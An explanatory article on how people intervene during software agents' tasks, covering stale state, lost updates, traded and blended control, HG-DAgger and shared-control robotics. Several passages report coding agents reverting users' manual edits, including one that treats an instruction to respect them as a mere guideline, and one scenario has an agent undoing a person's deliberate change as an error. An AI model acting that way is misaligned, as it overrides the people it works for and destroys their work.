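# Human intervention during a software agent's task, and the agent's out-of-date picture of the world

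## What happens when a person steps in during an agent's task

A software agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task on a computer over many steps, such as reading files, running commands or filling in web pages. After each step, the model chooses the next one. The task can take seconds or hours, and the person who set it often intervenes before it is finished by sending a correction, stopping the agent, completing a step by hand, or changing a file the agent is working on. People intervene for good reasons, mostly to catch mistakes. But the agent plans from what it read earlier, and the intervention may have made that information out of date. If the agent carries on without checking, it can destroy the person's work without either of them noticing.

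### The agent loop

In general, an agent observes, decides, acts and records, then starts over. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program sends the model a prompt containing the instructions and the user's request. The model replies with either a final message or a tool call, which is a request for the program to do something, such as print a file. The program carries out the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model replies with a final message. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a similar cycle in that company's coding agent, which gathers context, takes action and verifies results.

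Codex keeps its requests stateless, so all the model's information about the current task must be in the text it receives. While the loop runs, Codex only adds to that text, so the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one. This lets the server reuse earlier computation, which saves money. If the agent printed a file at 10:00, the prompt at 11:00 therefore still contains the 10:00 version. Even when Codex itself registers a change, such as a new working directory, it appends a message and leaves the earlier one in place.

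The world state is the actual condition of everything the task depends on, including files, databases, web pages and messages already sent. A snapshot is the agent's record of some part of the world state when it last looked. When the world has changed and the snapshot no longer matches it, the agent holds stale state. *OpenGCUA* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), a project on agents that operate a whole computer, expresses the same distinction in symbols, with *s* for the state of the computer, *m* for the agent's working state (its plan, its notes on progress and the observations it has kept) and *o* for the latest observation. The agent chooses its next action from *m* and *o*, so *s* affects the choice only through the part of it that the latest observation shows. If a person changes *s*, the agent's reasoning does not change until the agent looks again at the part that changed.

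A model can take in only so much text at once, so both Codex and Claude Code eventually replace the record of a long task with a shorter version. Claude Code's version is a summary that keeps the user's requests and key code snippets. Such a summary can keep an out-of-date value but omit the reading it came from.

### A timeout changed at 10:02

Suppose one line of a configuration file sets a program's timeout, the time it waits for a reply, to 30 seconds. Another line sets how much detail the program logs. A person asks an agent to turn on detailed logging. While the agent works, the person notices that slow requests are failing and raises the timeout to 60 seconds.

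| Time | Event | Timeout in the file | Timeout in the agent's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The agent reads the file | 30 | 30 |
| 10:02 | The person changes the timeout and saves | 60 | 30 |
| 10:03 | The agent writes back its whole edited copy | 30 | 30 |

The agent meant to change only the logging line, but it wrote the whole file from its 10:00 copy and so restored the old timeout. Database engineers call this a lost update, which happens when one writer overwrites another's change from an older copy. They have long weighed the risk of such collisions against speed. *A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels* explains that application designers can run simultaneous transactions under looser rules to gain throughput, at the risk of invalid data.

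The loss is hard to catch because the file and the agent's record agree again at 10:03, as the last row of the table shows. If the agent rereads the file to check its work, it finds what it expects and can truthfully report that detailed logging is on. The person learns of the loss when slow requests start failing again.

Rewriting a whole file is the most obvious way for an agent to lose a person's edit, but it is probably not the most common way for an agent to change a file. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of real sessions with coding agents, contains about 2 million tool calls. Edits to part of a file made up 14.0% of them and calls to file-writing tools 2.3%. Neither category includes shell commands, which can also rewrite files. An edit confined to the logging line would have preserved the person's 60, but the agent's picture of the file would still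 have been out of date. If the agent then wrote a second file with an overall deadline of 90 seconds, calculated as three attempts of 30 seconds each, nothing would have been overwritten, but the deadline would be wrong from the start.

In a variant of the story, the agent rereads the file at 10:03, just before writing, and finds 60 where its record has 30. The agent can't tell from the file who made the change or why. A person may have made it deliberately, another program may have made it, or one of the agent's own commands may have gone wrong. If the agent decides the change was an error, it will restore the earlier version of the line and then finish the logging change. The file ends up the same as in the original story, but this time the agent had current information and misread what the change meant.

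### Four kinds of intervention

| Intervention | What the person does | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Message | Adds, corrects or withdraws a requirement | The goal |
| Pause | Stops the agent for a while | The timing |
| Takeover | Performs steps of the task while the agent waits | The timing and the world state |
| Direct edit | Changes the files, pages or records that the agent is working on | The world state, and sometimes the goal by implication |

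Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, draws a similar division using the example of a car that parks itself. The driver can halt the car until some small children have passed, take the wheel for a while to avoid tree roots, or change the data or thresholds that the system uses. For Herrmann, an intervention is always temporary, in that the automation takes over again afterwards, but its effect on the surroundings may last. This combination causes trouble for a software agent because it resumes from a record made before the lasting change.

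Messages are the mildest kind of intervention. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) studied them in isolation on 165 web tasks. They altered each request so that a detail was missing, wrong or superfluous, then sent a correction when the agent was 60% of the way through. The corrections didn't change the web pages or invalidate any of the agent's progress. When the correction added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the six models tested and by now an old one, completed about 55% of the tasks within 30 further actions. That figure reflects the difficulty of the tasks as well as the difficulty of adapting, but it suggests that a changed goal is hard to adapt to even when the agent's picture of the world remains accurate.

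The effect of a pause depends largely on what the agent was doing when it came. In Claude Code, pressing the escape key cancels the running tool call at once, whereas a typed correction waits in a queue until any running calls have finished. A cancelled command may already have partly run, and a queued correction may arrive after the action it was meant to prevent. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) raises the open design questions of whether a system should abort immediately or finish the current step, and how it should roll back safely after a takeover.

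People often take over from agents during web tasks. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) had 20 people carry out 20 tasks each alongside an agent in the browser. They counted human actions as 21.6% of the total on assigned tasks and 16.1% on tasks that participants chose themselves. People stepped in when the agent clicked the wrong thing or got stuck in a loop, when it ignored a preference (sometimes one they had never mentioned), and when it met something it could not operate, such as a captcha. Some participants tended to keep control and finish the task themselves, while others consistently handed it back. Handing control back makes better use of the agent, but the agent may then act on an out-of-date snapshot from before the person stepped in.

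Unlike these other interventions, a direct edit may give the agent no signal at all. Herrmann's driver can do something comparable by standing between the car and the tree, so that the sensors register an obstacle and the car turns sooner. This works because the car keeps sensing as it moves. A coding agent that read a file at 10:00 does not keep watching it, so someone who then edits the file is relying on the agent to read it again. The edit can also imply an instruction. A person who raises a timeout to 60 presumably wants it to stay at 60, and the agent has to infer that from the number.

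### Three ways to go wrong

In the table of clock times, the failure is that the agent does not detect the person's change. In the Cursor forum thread *Need guidance on how to handle manual changes to files*, a user of the code editor complained that its built-in agent failed to detect manual changes and undid them in later edits. Someone explained in reply that changes made directly in the files are not part of the chat session, so the agent usually has no information about them. Claude Code addresses this by adding a note to the conversation when a file the agent has read changes on disk.

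An agent may notice that a person took over but fail to update its plan, and resume at the step where it stopped even though the person has since completed that step or made it pointless. For example, it might submit an order that the person has already submitted. Zhou and colleagues point out that when the person and the agent are using the same computer, a screen position that was right when the agent looked may be wrong by the time it clicks, and that the agent must not assume that its own actions caused every change it finds.

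In the variant, where the agent has seen the 60, it resists or undoes the change. This can happen even when the software explicitly informs the agent of a change. In another Cursor thread, *Agent reverts my manual edits in between queries*, a user described correcting some text by hand, asking for an extension of the feature and finding the corrections gone. The reply, apparently from the company, called this a known issue. It said that the agent receives a list of the user's edits with an instruction to respect them, but that for the model this instruction is "a guideline, not a hard rule". These individual complaints show that both failures occur in a product people use for daily work, but not how often they occur.

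It is useful to distinguish the three problems because a fix for one may not fix another. A version check tests, at the moment of writing, whether the file has changed since the agent read it. It would have blocked the 10:03 write in the original story but allowed the one in the variant, where the agent had just read the latest version.

### How often people change the files

The best available number comes from coding. *Benchmarking Coding Agents When Users Touch the Code* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) analysed the SWE-chat data and found that 59.0% of coding sessions contain changes attributed to the user in the repository (a software project's shared folder and its history). The paper's own benchmark, SWE-Touch, tests agents against mistaken user edits.

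It is less clear how much of this happens while the agent is working. SWE-chat's September 2026 release covers almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public repositories. Baumann and colleagues sort the sessions by who wrote the code that the user committed, meaning saved to the project's history. In 25.0% of sessions the person wrote all of it, in 33.9% both contributed, and in 41.1% the agent wrote at least 99%. The first two shares add up to 58.9%, so the 59.0% very likely reflects the same kind of count. But the logging tool works out authorship at the time of the commit. A line that the person typed before the agent started counts the same as one typed while the agent was working, so 59.0% is too high as an estimate of edits during a task.

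The figure may also be too low. An edit that the agent overwrote never reaches the commit, so the figure misses lost updates. Someone who changes one line in a 200-line commit has written only 0.5% of it, so the session counts as one that the agent wrote almost alone. Deletions leave no human lines to count, although people discarded roughly 30% of the code that agents produced in the sessions where Baumann and colleagues could trace it. The sample also leans towards early adopters, with about 16% of sessions coming from the repository of the company that makes the logging tool. The 59.0% supports the claim that people and agents routinely change the same projects, but it doesn't measure how often their edits conflict.

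In the same source's data on Claude Code sessions, the median turn, from a user's prompt to the agent's reply, lasts about 20 seconds, and nine in ten finish within a minute and a half. Users interrupt 4.5% of turns. Few people will open a file and edit it within 20 seconds, so most manual edits probably happen between turns, as they did for the Cursor user whose corrections vanished. These edits are no less risky, because each new turn starts from the accumulated record of the earlier ones. Some turns do last close to an hour, and an edit like the one at 10:02 could easily happen during one of them.

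### Four views on sharing a task

Designers disagree about how a person and an agent should work on the same task. Some want only one party in control at a time, so the agent stops before the person changes the timeout and resumes only after an explicit handover. Others favor blended control, an idea from the robotics field of shared control, in which the machine infers the person's goal and combines both parties' actions under an arbitration rule that determines whose action takes effect or in what proportion. A third group would give the agent a separate copy of the files, so the person's timeout of 60 and the agent's logging change are combined only in a later merge. A fourth would keep both parties in one workspace and have the system check every write, so it would reject the agent's 10:03 write because the file has changed since 10:00.

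## The case for one party in control at a time

The simplest arbitration rule gives all the control to one party until the person moves it to the other. Roboticists call this traded control.

When only one party is in control at a time, every action has exactly one author. If the timeout in the configuration file changes while the person is in control, the person changed it, and nobody has to work out later who did what. The software also doesn't need to infer the person's goal, which blended control requires, because the person carries out the step. And because the software isn't acting at the same time, the person sees the direct result of each action. This matters a great deal in driving, though it may seem a small benefit when editing a text file.

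### Taking the wheel from a learner

Imitation learning trains a controller, the novice, to copy a human expert. In its simplest form, behavioral cloning, the novice learns from recordings of the expert at work. Once a novice driver trained this way drifts off the expert's path, its errors compound because the recordings contain few examples of getting back. The DAgger algorithm addresses this by letting the novice drive some of the time while the expert keeps indicating what to do. At each time step, the car carries out either the expert's action or the novice's, chosen by a weighted coin toss.

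Under DAgger, only one party chooses each action, but control can switch at every step. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) argued that this switching is bad for the human. When the car obeys the steering wheel only some of the time, the driver experiences something like a lag and changes how they drive. Pilots who sense that an automatic system has reduced their control tend to overcorrect, and the pilot and the system then work against each other. Switching between two controllers in the wrong way can also cause instability, even if each controller is stable alone.

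In human-gated DAgger, or HG-DAgger, the expert watches the novice drive, takes over when the car enters a state that looks unsafe, steers it back to safety and returns control. In simplified notation, the car's action is

*a* = *g* · *h* + (1 − *g*) · *n*

where *h* is the expert's choice, *n* is the novice's choice and *g* is the gate. The gate is 1 while the expert is in control and 0 otherwise, so the sum always reduces to one of the two choices. (With values in between, it would describe a form of blended control.) The algorithm collects new training examples only while *g* is 1, so the novice learns from what the expert did with full control of the car.

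Kelly and colleagues compared the three methods on a two-lane road where the car had to weave between stationary cars. Each novice started with 10,000 recorded expert actions and then went through five more rounds of training, most of which added another 2,000 actions. In simulation, the HG-DAgger novice learned faster and more steadily. The DAgger novice became erratic in the later rounds, when the coin toss gave it control more often, and Kelly and colleagues suggest that the perceived lag had degraded the expert's input by then. On a real car with simulated obstacles, the HG-DAgger novice had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger novice had one collision and left the road once, and the behavioral cloning novice had one collision and left the road six times. These counts are very small, and Kelly and colleagues treat them only as a reason for further trials.

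The takeovers also showed where the novice was weak. The novice was a group of neural networks, and the method measured doubt by how much they disagreed. It set a danger threshold at the average doubt recorded in the most recent quarter of takeovers. In simulation, novices that started above the threshold collided about 12 times as often as those that started below it. A clean takeover marks the moment when a person judged that the machine could no longer cope. That moment is harder to identify when the two parties' actions are mixed together.

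### Pause, takeover and handback in software

Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research prototype, applies the same pattern to web tasks. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes how the person first approves a written plan. A lead agent called the Orchestrator then assigns each step to another agent, such as one that operates a browser. The person can pause at any point, and Magentic-UI immediately gives them control of the browser embedded in its window. A notice tells them that they are in control and should notify the agent of any changes. When they have finished, they send a message to resume the task.

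The notice leaves much of the work of keeping the agent informed to the person. In one of the paper's examples, an employee has the agent book a shuttle to work and interrupts it to pick a different seat. If the employee resumes the task without mentioning the seat, the agent can still discover the change from the screenshot of the current page in its browser reports. The Orchestrator also checks every round whether the current step is complete and whether the plan needs revising. But the screenshot doesn't show what the employee did on other pages, or why they chose that seat.

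According to *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI's help page for a product it has since discontinued, the agent captured no screenshots while a person controlled the browser. OpenAI designed this takeover mode to hide some of the person's actions and so protect passwords. When the person returned control, the agent tried to resume the workflow from where it had stood before, but sometimes it had to re-establish the run or ask the person to take over again.

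The replacement, ChatGPT Work, has a narrower kind of takeover for signing in. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a secure form that sends the username and password directly to the remote browser without showing them to the model. The agent then resumes with the signed-in session. This is a good use of traded control because the person makes one known change, which the agent can expect. The arrangement is looser in the desktop app, where the person and ChatGPT can see the same page and ChatGPT can wait during a sign-in, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*.

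A handover also needs a working interface. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* reports that the cloud browser sometimes asked for a manual takeover while its interface was frozen. The agent was waiting for a person who couldn't act, so in effect nobody was in control.

People usually take over from a coding agent informally. They interrupt it, do something in their own editor or terminal, and type a new message. Claude Code's automatic note about changed files covers part of what the agent missed. But if the person deploys the program by hand, they may not change any file the agent has read, so the agent could try to deploy it again.

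### What the agent misses while it waits

Traded control prevents two parties from acting at once, but it doesn't update the agent's record. Suppose the person pauses the agent at 10:01, raises the timeout from 30 to 60 at 10:02 and hands back control at 10:03. No actions overlap, but if the agent then writes the whole file from its 10:00 copy, the timeout returns to 30 and the person's edit is lost, just as it was without the pause.

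The car in the HG-DAgger experiments doesn't have this problem, because its novice chooses each action from current readings of the car's position, orientation, speed, and distances to the lane edges and the nearest obstacles. A software agent also relies on its record of what it saw earlier, so the robotics case for traded control applies to software only if the agent checks the current state before it resumes.

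Recording what the person does would help. HG-DAgger does this during every takeover, but ChatGPT agent took no screenshots during takeovers, for good privacy reasons. Guo and colleagues studied web agents using CowPilot, a browser extension that logs both the person's and the agent's actions. When they removed the human actions from the history they gave one model, its accuracy at predicting the next intervention fell from 81.4% to 76.3%. Predicting an intervention differs from resuming after one, but the drop suggests that a person's past actions carry information that the current page lacks.

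### How people trade control in practice

The resulting dataset, CowCorpus, contains 400 web trajectories with 2,748 agent actions and 1,476 human ones. By these totals, humans took about 35% of the actions, well above the shares that the same paper gives for its two types of task, so all of these figures are rough. CowPilot highlights each action the agent proposes, and the person can let it proceed, pause it or take over.

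Guo and colleagues sorted the participants into four groups based on how often each one stepped in, how much they did themselves, how late in the task they acted, and how often the agent acted again afterwards.

| Group | Stepping in | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Hands-off | Rarely | The agent finishes most tasks alone |
| Collaborative | Selectively, and earlier in the task | The person consistently hands control back |
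| Hands-on | Often, and fairly late | Control alternates between the two |
| Takeover | Seldom, and usually late | The person tends to keep control and finish |

The researchers set the clustering method to produce four groups from only 20 people, so the range of behavior is more informative than the number of groups. People who finish the task themselves hardly ever expose the agent to stale state, because it doesn't resume, whereas those in the collaborative group do so nearly every time they intervene.

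Besides correcting errors, people sometimes took over to prevent a mistake, especially one they couldn't undo. Others discovered a preference only by watching, as when they asked for toothpaste without naming a brand and then objected to what the agent was doing. Better instructions would have prevented some of these interventions, but not all, because people didn't always know what they wanted until they saw the agent do something else.

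If an agent could predict when a person was about to step in, it could offer control at that moment and nobody would need to watch. Guo and colleagues trained models to predict this before each agent action. People intervened at about one in seven of the 251 test steps, so a rule that always predicts "no intervention" is right 85.3% of the time. The best trained model, a version of Gemma 27B, also scored 85.3%. Unlike the fixed rule, it caught some interventions (8 of 37, calculated from its precision and recall), with 8 false alarms. The paper's headline improvement of 61.4–63.4% is a gain in percentage points over the same models before training, when Gemma predicted an intervention at almost nine steps in ten. General-purpose models such as GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet were less accurate than the fixed rule, but they are old and current models may do better.

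Users nevertheless liked an agent that asked only when such a model predicted they would intervene. Sixteen people rated it 36.8% higher on average than participants had rated the original agent. Only four of the sixteen had used both versions. The study also didn't test an agent that simply asked less often, so the improvement may come from fewer prompts rather than better-timed ones.

Much more data is available for coding. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code, using data from late 2025 and early 2026. By default, users must approve each action, but they can turn on full auto-approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, users went from interrupting about 5% of turns to about 9%.

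Anthropic interprets the two trends as one change of strategy, in which people stop approving every step and instead let the agent work until something needs their attention. That is close to traded control, and experienced users' shift towards it gives some support to the case for having one party in control at a time. The trends have other possible explanations, some of which the study raises. The default setting pushes beginners towards approving each step, and experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more correction.

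But in coding, at least, people mostly interrupt the agent to redirect it and then give back control, rather than to take over the work. When Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 of these interruptions by reason, the largest group, 32%, supplied missing technical context or corrections. Only 7% came from people who wanted to do the next step themselves, such as testing, deploying or committing the code.

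The agent can also start the handover. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks, according to the summary Kostov reposted in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*. The most common reason, at 35%, was to offer a choice between approaches, and 12% of stops were to request credentials or access. When the agent asks for help itself, people can watch it less, provided it recognizes when it needs help. The study warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Mozannar and colleagues had the same problem with Magentic-UI. They had no reliable signal of when to interrupt someone, so they settled on a rule that the other agents should try first.

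### The cost of watching

An agent that asks for help only when it detects a problem won't ask about the problems it misses, so a person has to watch for those. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that HG-DAgger, which relies on such a person, doesn't suit settings where the expert can't quickly identify and react to danger. A driver looking through the windshield can do this, but someone supervising a software agent often can't, because the mistake may be in a file they don't have open and its effects may appear much later.

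Watching also uses up the time the agent should save. On the standard tasks in CowCorpus, the agent acted for an average of 93 seconds and the person for 24. Participants had to keep watching during those 93 seconds. When Guo and colleagues asked whether they had finished faster than they would have alone, the average answer was a neutral 4.05 out of 7.

The problem grows when one person runs several agents. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 interactive agents were working six hours for every employee hour, and human attention had become the bottleneck. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) cites the same study's finding that an engineer or researcher there would need 424 hours to read a week's output from their agents, far more than the 168 hours in a week. Nobody has to read every line to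 supervise well, but at that volume a person can't watch the agents as closely as HG-DAgger assumes.

Asking the agents to call for help doesn't entirely solve this either, because their calls compete with each other. Hochstein quotes an engineer's complaint that one agent in effect announces "I need my juice box opened and it's an emergency" as urgently as another reports a bleeding finger. Hochstein thinks the agents can't judge when an interruption is worth it because they lack a good model of what the engineer is doing.

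### Designing for people who look in now and then

Jin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Calm Agent*, accept that people won't watch continuously and propose to make occasional visits enough. They argue that a task should keep running while the person does something else, and that a person who returns should be able to understand it without reading through a conversation. They distinguish visits to delegate (set or revise the goal in words), to adjust (use a control such as a pause button) and to check (just look at the state of the task).

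All three work on one stored description of the task, containing its goal, constraints, observed state, available actions and history. The agent updates the state as it works, and the person's screen shows the result. Orvlet, the paper's desktop prototype, reduces each task to a small label at the edge of the screen that fades after three seconds without activity. If the agent needs information, its question appears there without moving the cursor from what the person is typing, and stays until the person reads or dismisses it.

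This is a reasonable way to reduce the burden of routine monitoring. It works less well for mistakes that the agent doesn't notice, because a label showing normal progress gives the person no reason to look closer. The prototype's scenarios are also low-stakes, such as background music, clocks, a project's GitHub star count and share prices, where a late intervention does little harm. Jin and colleagues leave open how to coordinate requests from several tasks at once, because grouping them reduces interruptions but can delay an urgent one.

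The shared description also helps with stale state, but only for changes the system observes. The task's record includes edits made through Orvlet's controls but may miss those made in another program. Jin and colleagues ask that the interface show uncertainty when the agent can't establish the current state, which would at least warn a returning person not to trust the display.

Orvlet's design supports the rule of one party in control at a time, but also relaxes it. A person can turn down the volume or change a timer without first stopping the agent and taking over the task. The agent continues with the rest, which works as long as the two don't need to change the same thing.

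## The case for blending control by inferring what the person wants

Traded control works well when either party could carry out the next step alone. In teleoperation, where a person steers a robot from a distance, often neither can. The person knows which object they want, but their joystick is noisy and may control fewer directions of movement than the robot's arm has. The robot can move precisely but hasn't been told which object to reach for. Under shared control, the robot infers the person's goal and helps them towards it, and the person can correct the robot without stopping it first.

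### Averaging two actions

Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, described this kind of help as policy blending. At each moment, the robot combines two commands:

executed action = (1 − α) · *U* + α · *P*

*U* is the person's input, *P* is the action the robot would take towards the goal it has inferred, and α is the robot's share of control, from 0 to 1. Suppose the person pushes the arm forward at 10 centimeters per second, while the robot would move it left at the same speed. With α at 0.3, the arm moves forward at 7 centimeters per second and left at 3. α rises gradually with the robot's confidence in the inferred goal, whereas the gate in HG-DAgger is always 0 or 1.

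In *Assistive Teleoperation* (2012), they explain how the robot can infer that goal. The method assumes that people move fairly efficiently, and it calculates how much of a detour the path so far would be for each possible goal:

extra cost = cost of the path so far + lowest cost from here to the goal − lowest cost from the start to the goal

The probability of each goal is proportional to its prior probability times *e* to the power of minus the extra cost. Suppose a bottle and a box are equally likely at the start. If the person's path has an extra cost of 0.5 for the bottle and 3 for the box, the probabilities become about 92% and 8%. Dragan and Srinivasa found that even a simple cost, the sum of squared velocities along the path, worked well in practice. But some of their users headed straight for an object while others moved along one dimension at a time, so a good predictor has to adapt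 to the individual.

*Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks* (2012) tested how much a robot should help. Eight students used their arm movements to steer the robot HERB towards the farther of two objects. The robot's confidence was max(0, 1 − *d*/*D*), where *d* was the distance to the object it was aiming for and *D* a fixed limit. A timid version raised α, the robot's share of control, with confidence up to a ceiling, so the person never lost control entirely. An aggressive version took control as soon as confidence passed a minimum. In half of the tasks, the researchers made the robot aim for whichever object was closer, which at first was the wrong one.

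When the robot inferred the right object and the grasp was hard, every participant was faster with aggressive help. When it inferred the wrong object, timid help was faster and participants clearly preferred it. Preferences were split on easy tasks where the robot was right, because some participants wanted to stay in control even if that took slightly longer. Overall, the aggressive version took 19.4 seconds longer in tasks that averaged about 28 seconds, although it would have done better if the robot had been wrong less than half the time. Participants also said they stopped trusting the aggressive version after seeing it make a mistake.

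The confidence formula measures how close the arm is to an object, so confidence can be high when the arm is just passing the wrong one. Giving the robot more control as its confidence rises protects the person only if that confidence is justified.

A fixed weight isn't a good alternative. Maeda (2022), in *Blending Primitive Policies in Shared Control for Assisted Teleoperation*, simulated an operator steering around an obstacle and searched for the largest share of control the robot could have without a collision. That share was 0.1 in one scene and 0.6 in another that differed only in where the obstacle stood.

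### When the average hits the obstacle

Even a well-chosen weight can't rescue an average of two incompatible plans. Suppose an obstacle stands straight ahead, at position 0. The person steers to the left of it, at −1, and the robot steers to the right, at +1. Both routes are safe, but equal weights give

0.5 · (−1) + 0.5 · (+1) = 0

and the robot hits the obstacle. Adjusting the weights slightly doesn't help. If the obstacle extends from −0.5 to +0.5, every α between 0.25 and 0.75 causes a collision. One party needs more than three quarters of the control, which is close to traded control again.

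Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, criticizes linear blending for reducing each party's possible paths to a single best one before combining them. Trautman proves that this works when each party's likely paths form a single cluster around one best path. The weighted average is then the best compromise, and the robot's share falls as its uncertainty grows. But when either party has several distinct good options, such as passing left or right of an obstacle, the average is generally not the best choice for agreement, safety and efficiency together, however agreement is measured.

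Trautman also objects to using the same evidence twice. If the robot chooses its goal based on the person's movements and then averages its action with them, the person's movements influence the result more than they should.

Trautman proposes keeping all the safe routes available and choosing among them based on what the person is doing. In a simplified version of the example, the robot rates the right-hand route at 0.6 and the left-hand one at 0.4. It multiplies each rating by an agreement score, *e* to the power of −(difference from the person's path)²/2. The left-hand route matches the person's path, so its agreement score is 1 and its total is 0.4. The right-hand route differs by 2, so its agreement score is about 0.14 and its total about 0.08. The robot goes left with the person and can still help them avoid the obstacle. Trautman ran no experiments, so the case against averaging is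 stronger than the case for this replacement.

Yousefi, Chen and Sharf (2023), in *Hierarchical Planning and Policy Shaping Shared Autonomy for Articulated Robots*, call the alternative to blending "policy shaping". The machine receives only the robot's command, which already takes the person's input into account, instead of a mixture of the robot's and the person's commands. This avoids averaging two signals that may differ in meaning, but it requires more computation, and users have reported feeling less comfortable with it.

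### Choosing the best action across several goals

The evidence about comfort comes partly from Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*. They wanted a robot to help before it was confident about any single goal, since on a cluttered table that moment may come late or never. They treated the goal as a hidden variable and had the robot choose the action with the lowest average cost:

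average cost of an action = sum over goals of (probability of the goal × cost of the action for that goal)

An action's cost for each goal covers the action and everything still needed to reach that goal afterwards. Suppose a cup is ahead to the left and a canteen is ahead to the right, with the following made-up costs.

| Action | Cost if the goal is the cup | Cost if the goal is the canteen | Average at 50% each | Average at 90% cup |
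|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Left | 7 | 11 | 9 | 7.4 |
| Right | 11 | 7 | 9 | 10.6 |

While the goals are equally likely, the robot moves forward, which helps with both. Once the probability that the person wants the cup reaches 90%, the robot turns left. A method that waited until it could pick a goal would have given no help at the start.

This method averages costs rather than movements, which matters for the obstacle example. If the cost includes collisions, going straight ahead is expensive whichever goal the person has, so the robot avoids it. (The simple cost function in the experiment left out collisions.)

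Computing the optimal action is too hard, so Javdani and colleagues used an approximation called hindsight optimization. It evaluates each action as though the robot were about to learn the person's true goal, so the robot never moves just to find out what the person wants. They see this as an advantage because users would probably find such probing frustrating.

The robot also had to avoid reinforcing its own guesses. If it moved towards the cup and then treated the arm's new position as evidence, it would assign a higher probability to the person wanting the cup, even if the person had done nothing. Javdani and colleagues therefore calculated the probabilities only from the person's inputs.

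Ten people with experience in robotics used joysticks to grasp a canteen, a block and a cup with each of two systems, one using hindsight optimization and the other a standard form of blending based on Dragan and Srinivasa's work. Participants were significantly faster with hindsight optimization and gave significantly less input, but they tended to prefer blending. Their average rating was 2.9 on a scale from 1 (prefer blending) to 7 (prefer hindsight optimization). The preference wasn't statistically significant, and a preference for either system would have been hard to establish with ten people.

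The recordings suggest why opinions differed. Some people who liked the new system let the robot do most of the work and corrected it only when necessary. Those who preferred blending often pushed against the robot's help, which suggests that it was approaching the object in a way they didn't want. A robot can get in the way like this even when it has inferred the right object. One participant admitted to being faster after some practice but disliked feeling that the system had a mind of its own.

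Another approach is to change the person's input as little as possible. In *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy* (2020), Schaff and Walter trained agents to make only the adjustments needed to satisfy constraints that didn't depend on the person's goal. This improved performance in a simulated lunar lander and a quadrotor task. Such an agent can keep a pilot from crashing without knowing where they want to land, but it can't do much to help them get there.

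### Leaving the choice to the person

*Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies* (Oh, Toussaint and Mainprice, 2021) proposed giving the person more control at decision points, where the robot has several reasonable options. The robot calculates what it would do for each possible goal. If those actions point in roughly the same direction, or one goal is much more likely than the rest, the robot takes more control. Otherwise, the person does. In the obstacle example, the person would choose left or right, and the robot would then help steer around the edge.

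The robot learned this rule through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from the rewards it receives. At decision points, the reward fell as the executed action differed more from the person's action. Elsewhere, it fell as the executed action differed more from what the robot would have done to pursue the person's true goal, which the system learned at the end of each attempt. The robot also received penalties for collisions and a reward for reaching the object.

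Oh and colleagues tested the learned rule on simulated users, with 15 attempts for each type of user. A user who steered straight at the goal, ignoring the obstacle, succeeded 11 times without help and had 7 collisions. With the rule, that user succeeded 13 times and had 2 collisions. A user who misjudged the object's position went from 3 successes to 8. Users whose steering was only noisy succeeded 14 times out of 15 with or without the rule. No real people took part, so it remains unclear whether they would notice that they had more control at a decision point or know what to do with it.

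### A push as evidence about the objective

So far, the robot has known how to do the task but not what the goal is. It may also be wrong about how to do the task. Suppose a robot is carrying someone's coffee mug too high above a table, and the person pushes its arm down. Under the usual control method, the arm yields like a spring and returns to its planned path when the person lets go, so they have to keep pushing until the robot has finished.

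Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, argued that a person's push on a robot contains information about what the robot should be doing. They described a task by measurable features, such as a mug's height, angle and distance from a person. The robot scores each possible path by multiplying each feature by a weight, θ, and adding the results, then follows the path with the best score. The person knows the right weights, but the robot has to estimate them.

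When the person pushes, the robot first works out what path they seem to want by bending its planned path in the direction of the push. It then updates its weights:

new θ = old θ + *k* · (features of the corrected path − features of the planned path)

where *k* sets how fast it learns. Suppose the planned path scores 0.2 for closeness to the table and the corrected one 0.5. If *k* is 1, the weight on closeness rises by 0.3. The robot then plans the rest of the task again with the new weights and keeps the mug lower after the person lets go.

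In a user study, Bajcsy and colleagues gave a robot arm the wrong objective for three tasks: keeping a cup upright, staying close to a table and avoiding a laptop. Participants corrected the arm by pushing it. In all three tasks, they used less effort and spent less time pushing when the robot learned from their corrections than when it always returned to its original path. The researchers chose each objective, showed participants the desired behavior and gave the robot the relevant features in advance. This made the pushes easier to interpret than they would be in a kitchen, where the person may care about something the robot has no feature for.

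People also change things by accident. Someone pushing an arm down may tilt the mug at the same time, and a robot that learns from every aspect of the push will conclude that the person wanted it tilted. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) addressed this by having the robot update only the feature most closely related to the correction. They also point out that if a person pushes the arm closer to one table, a robot that learns an objective rather than a path will move closer to the next table without another push.

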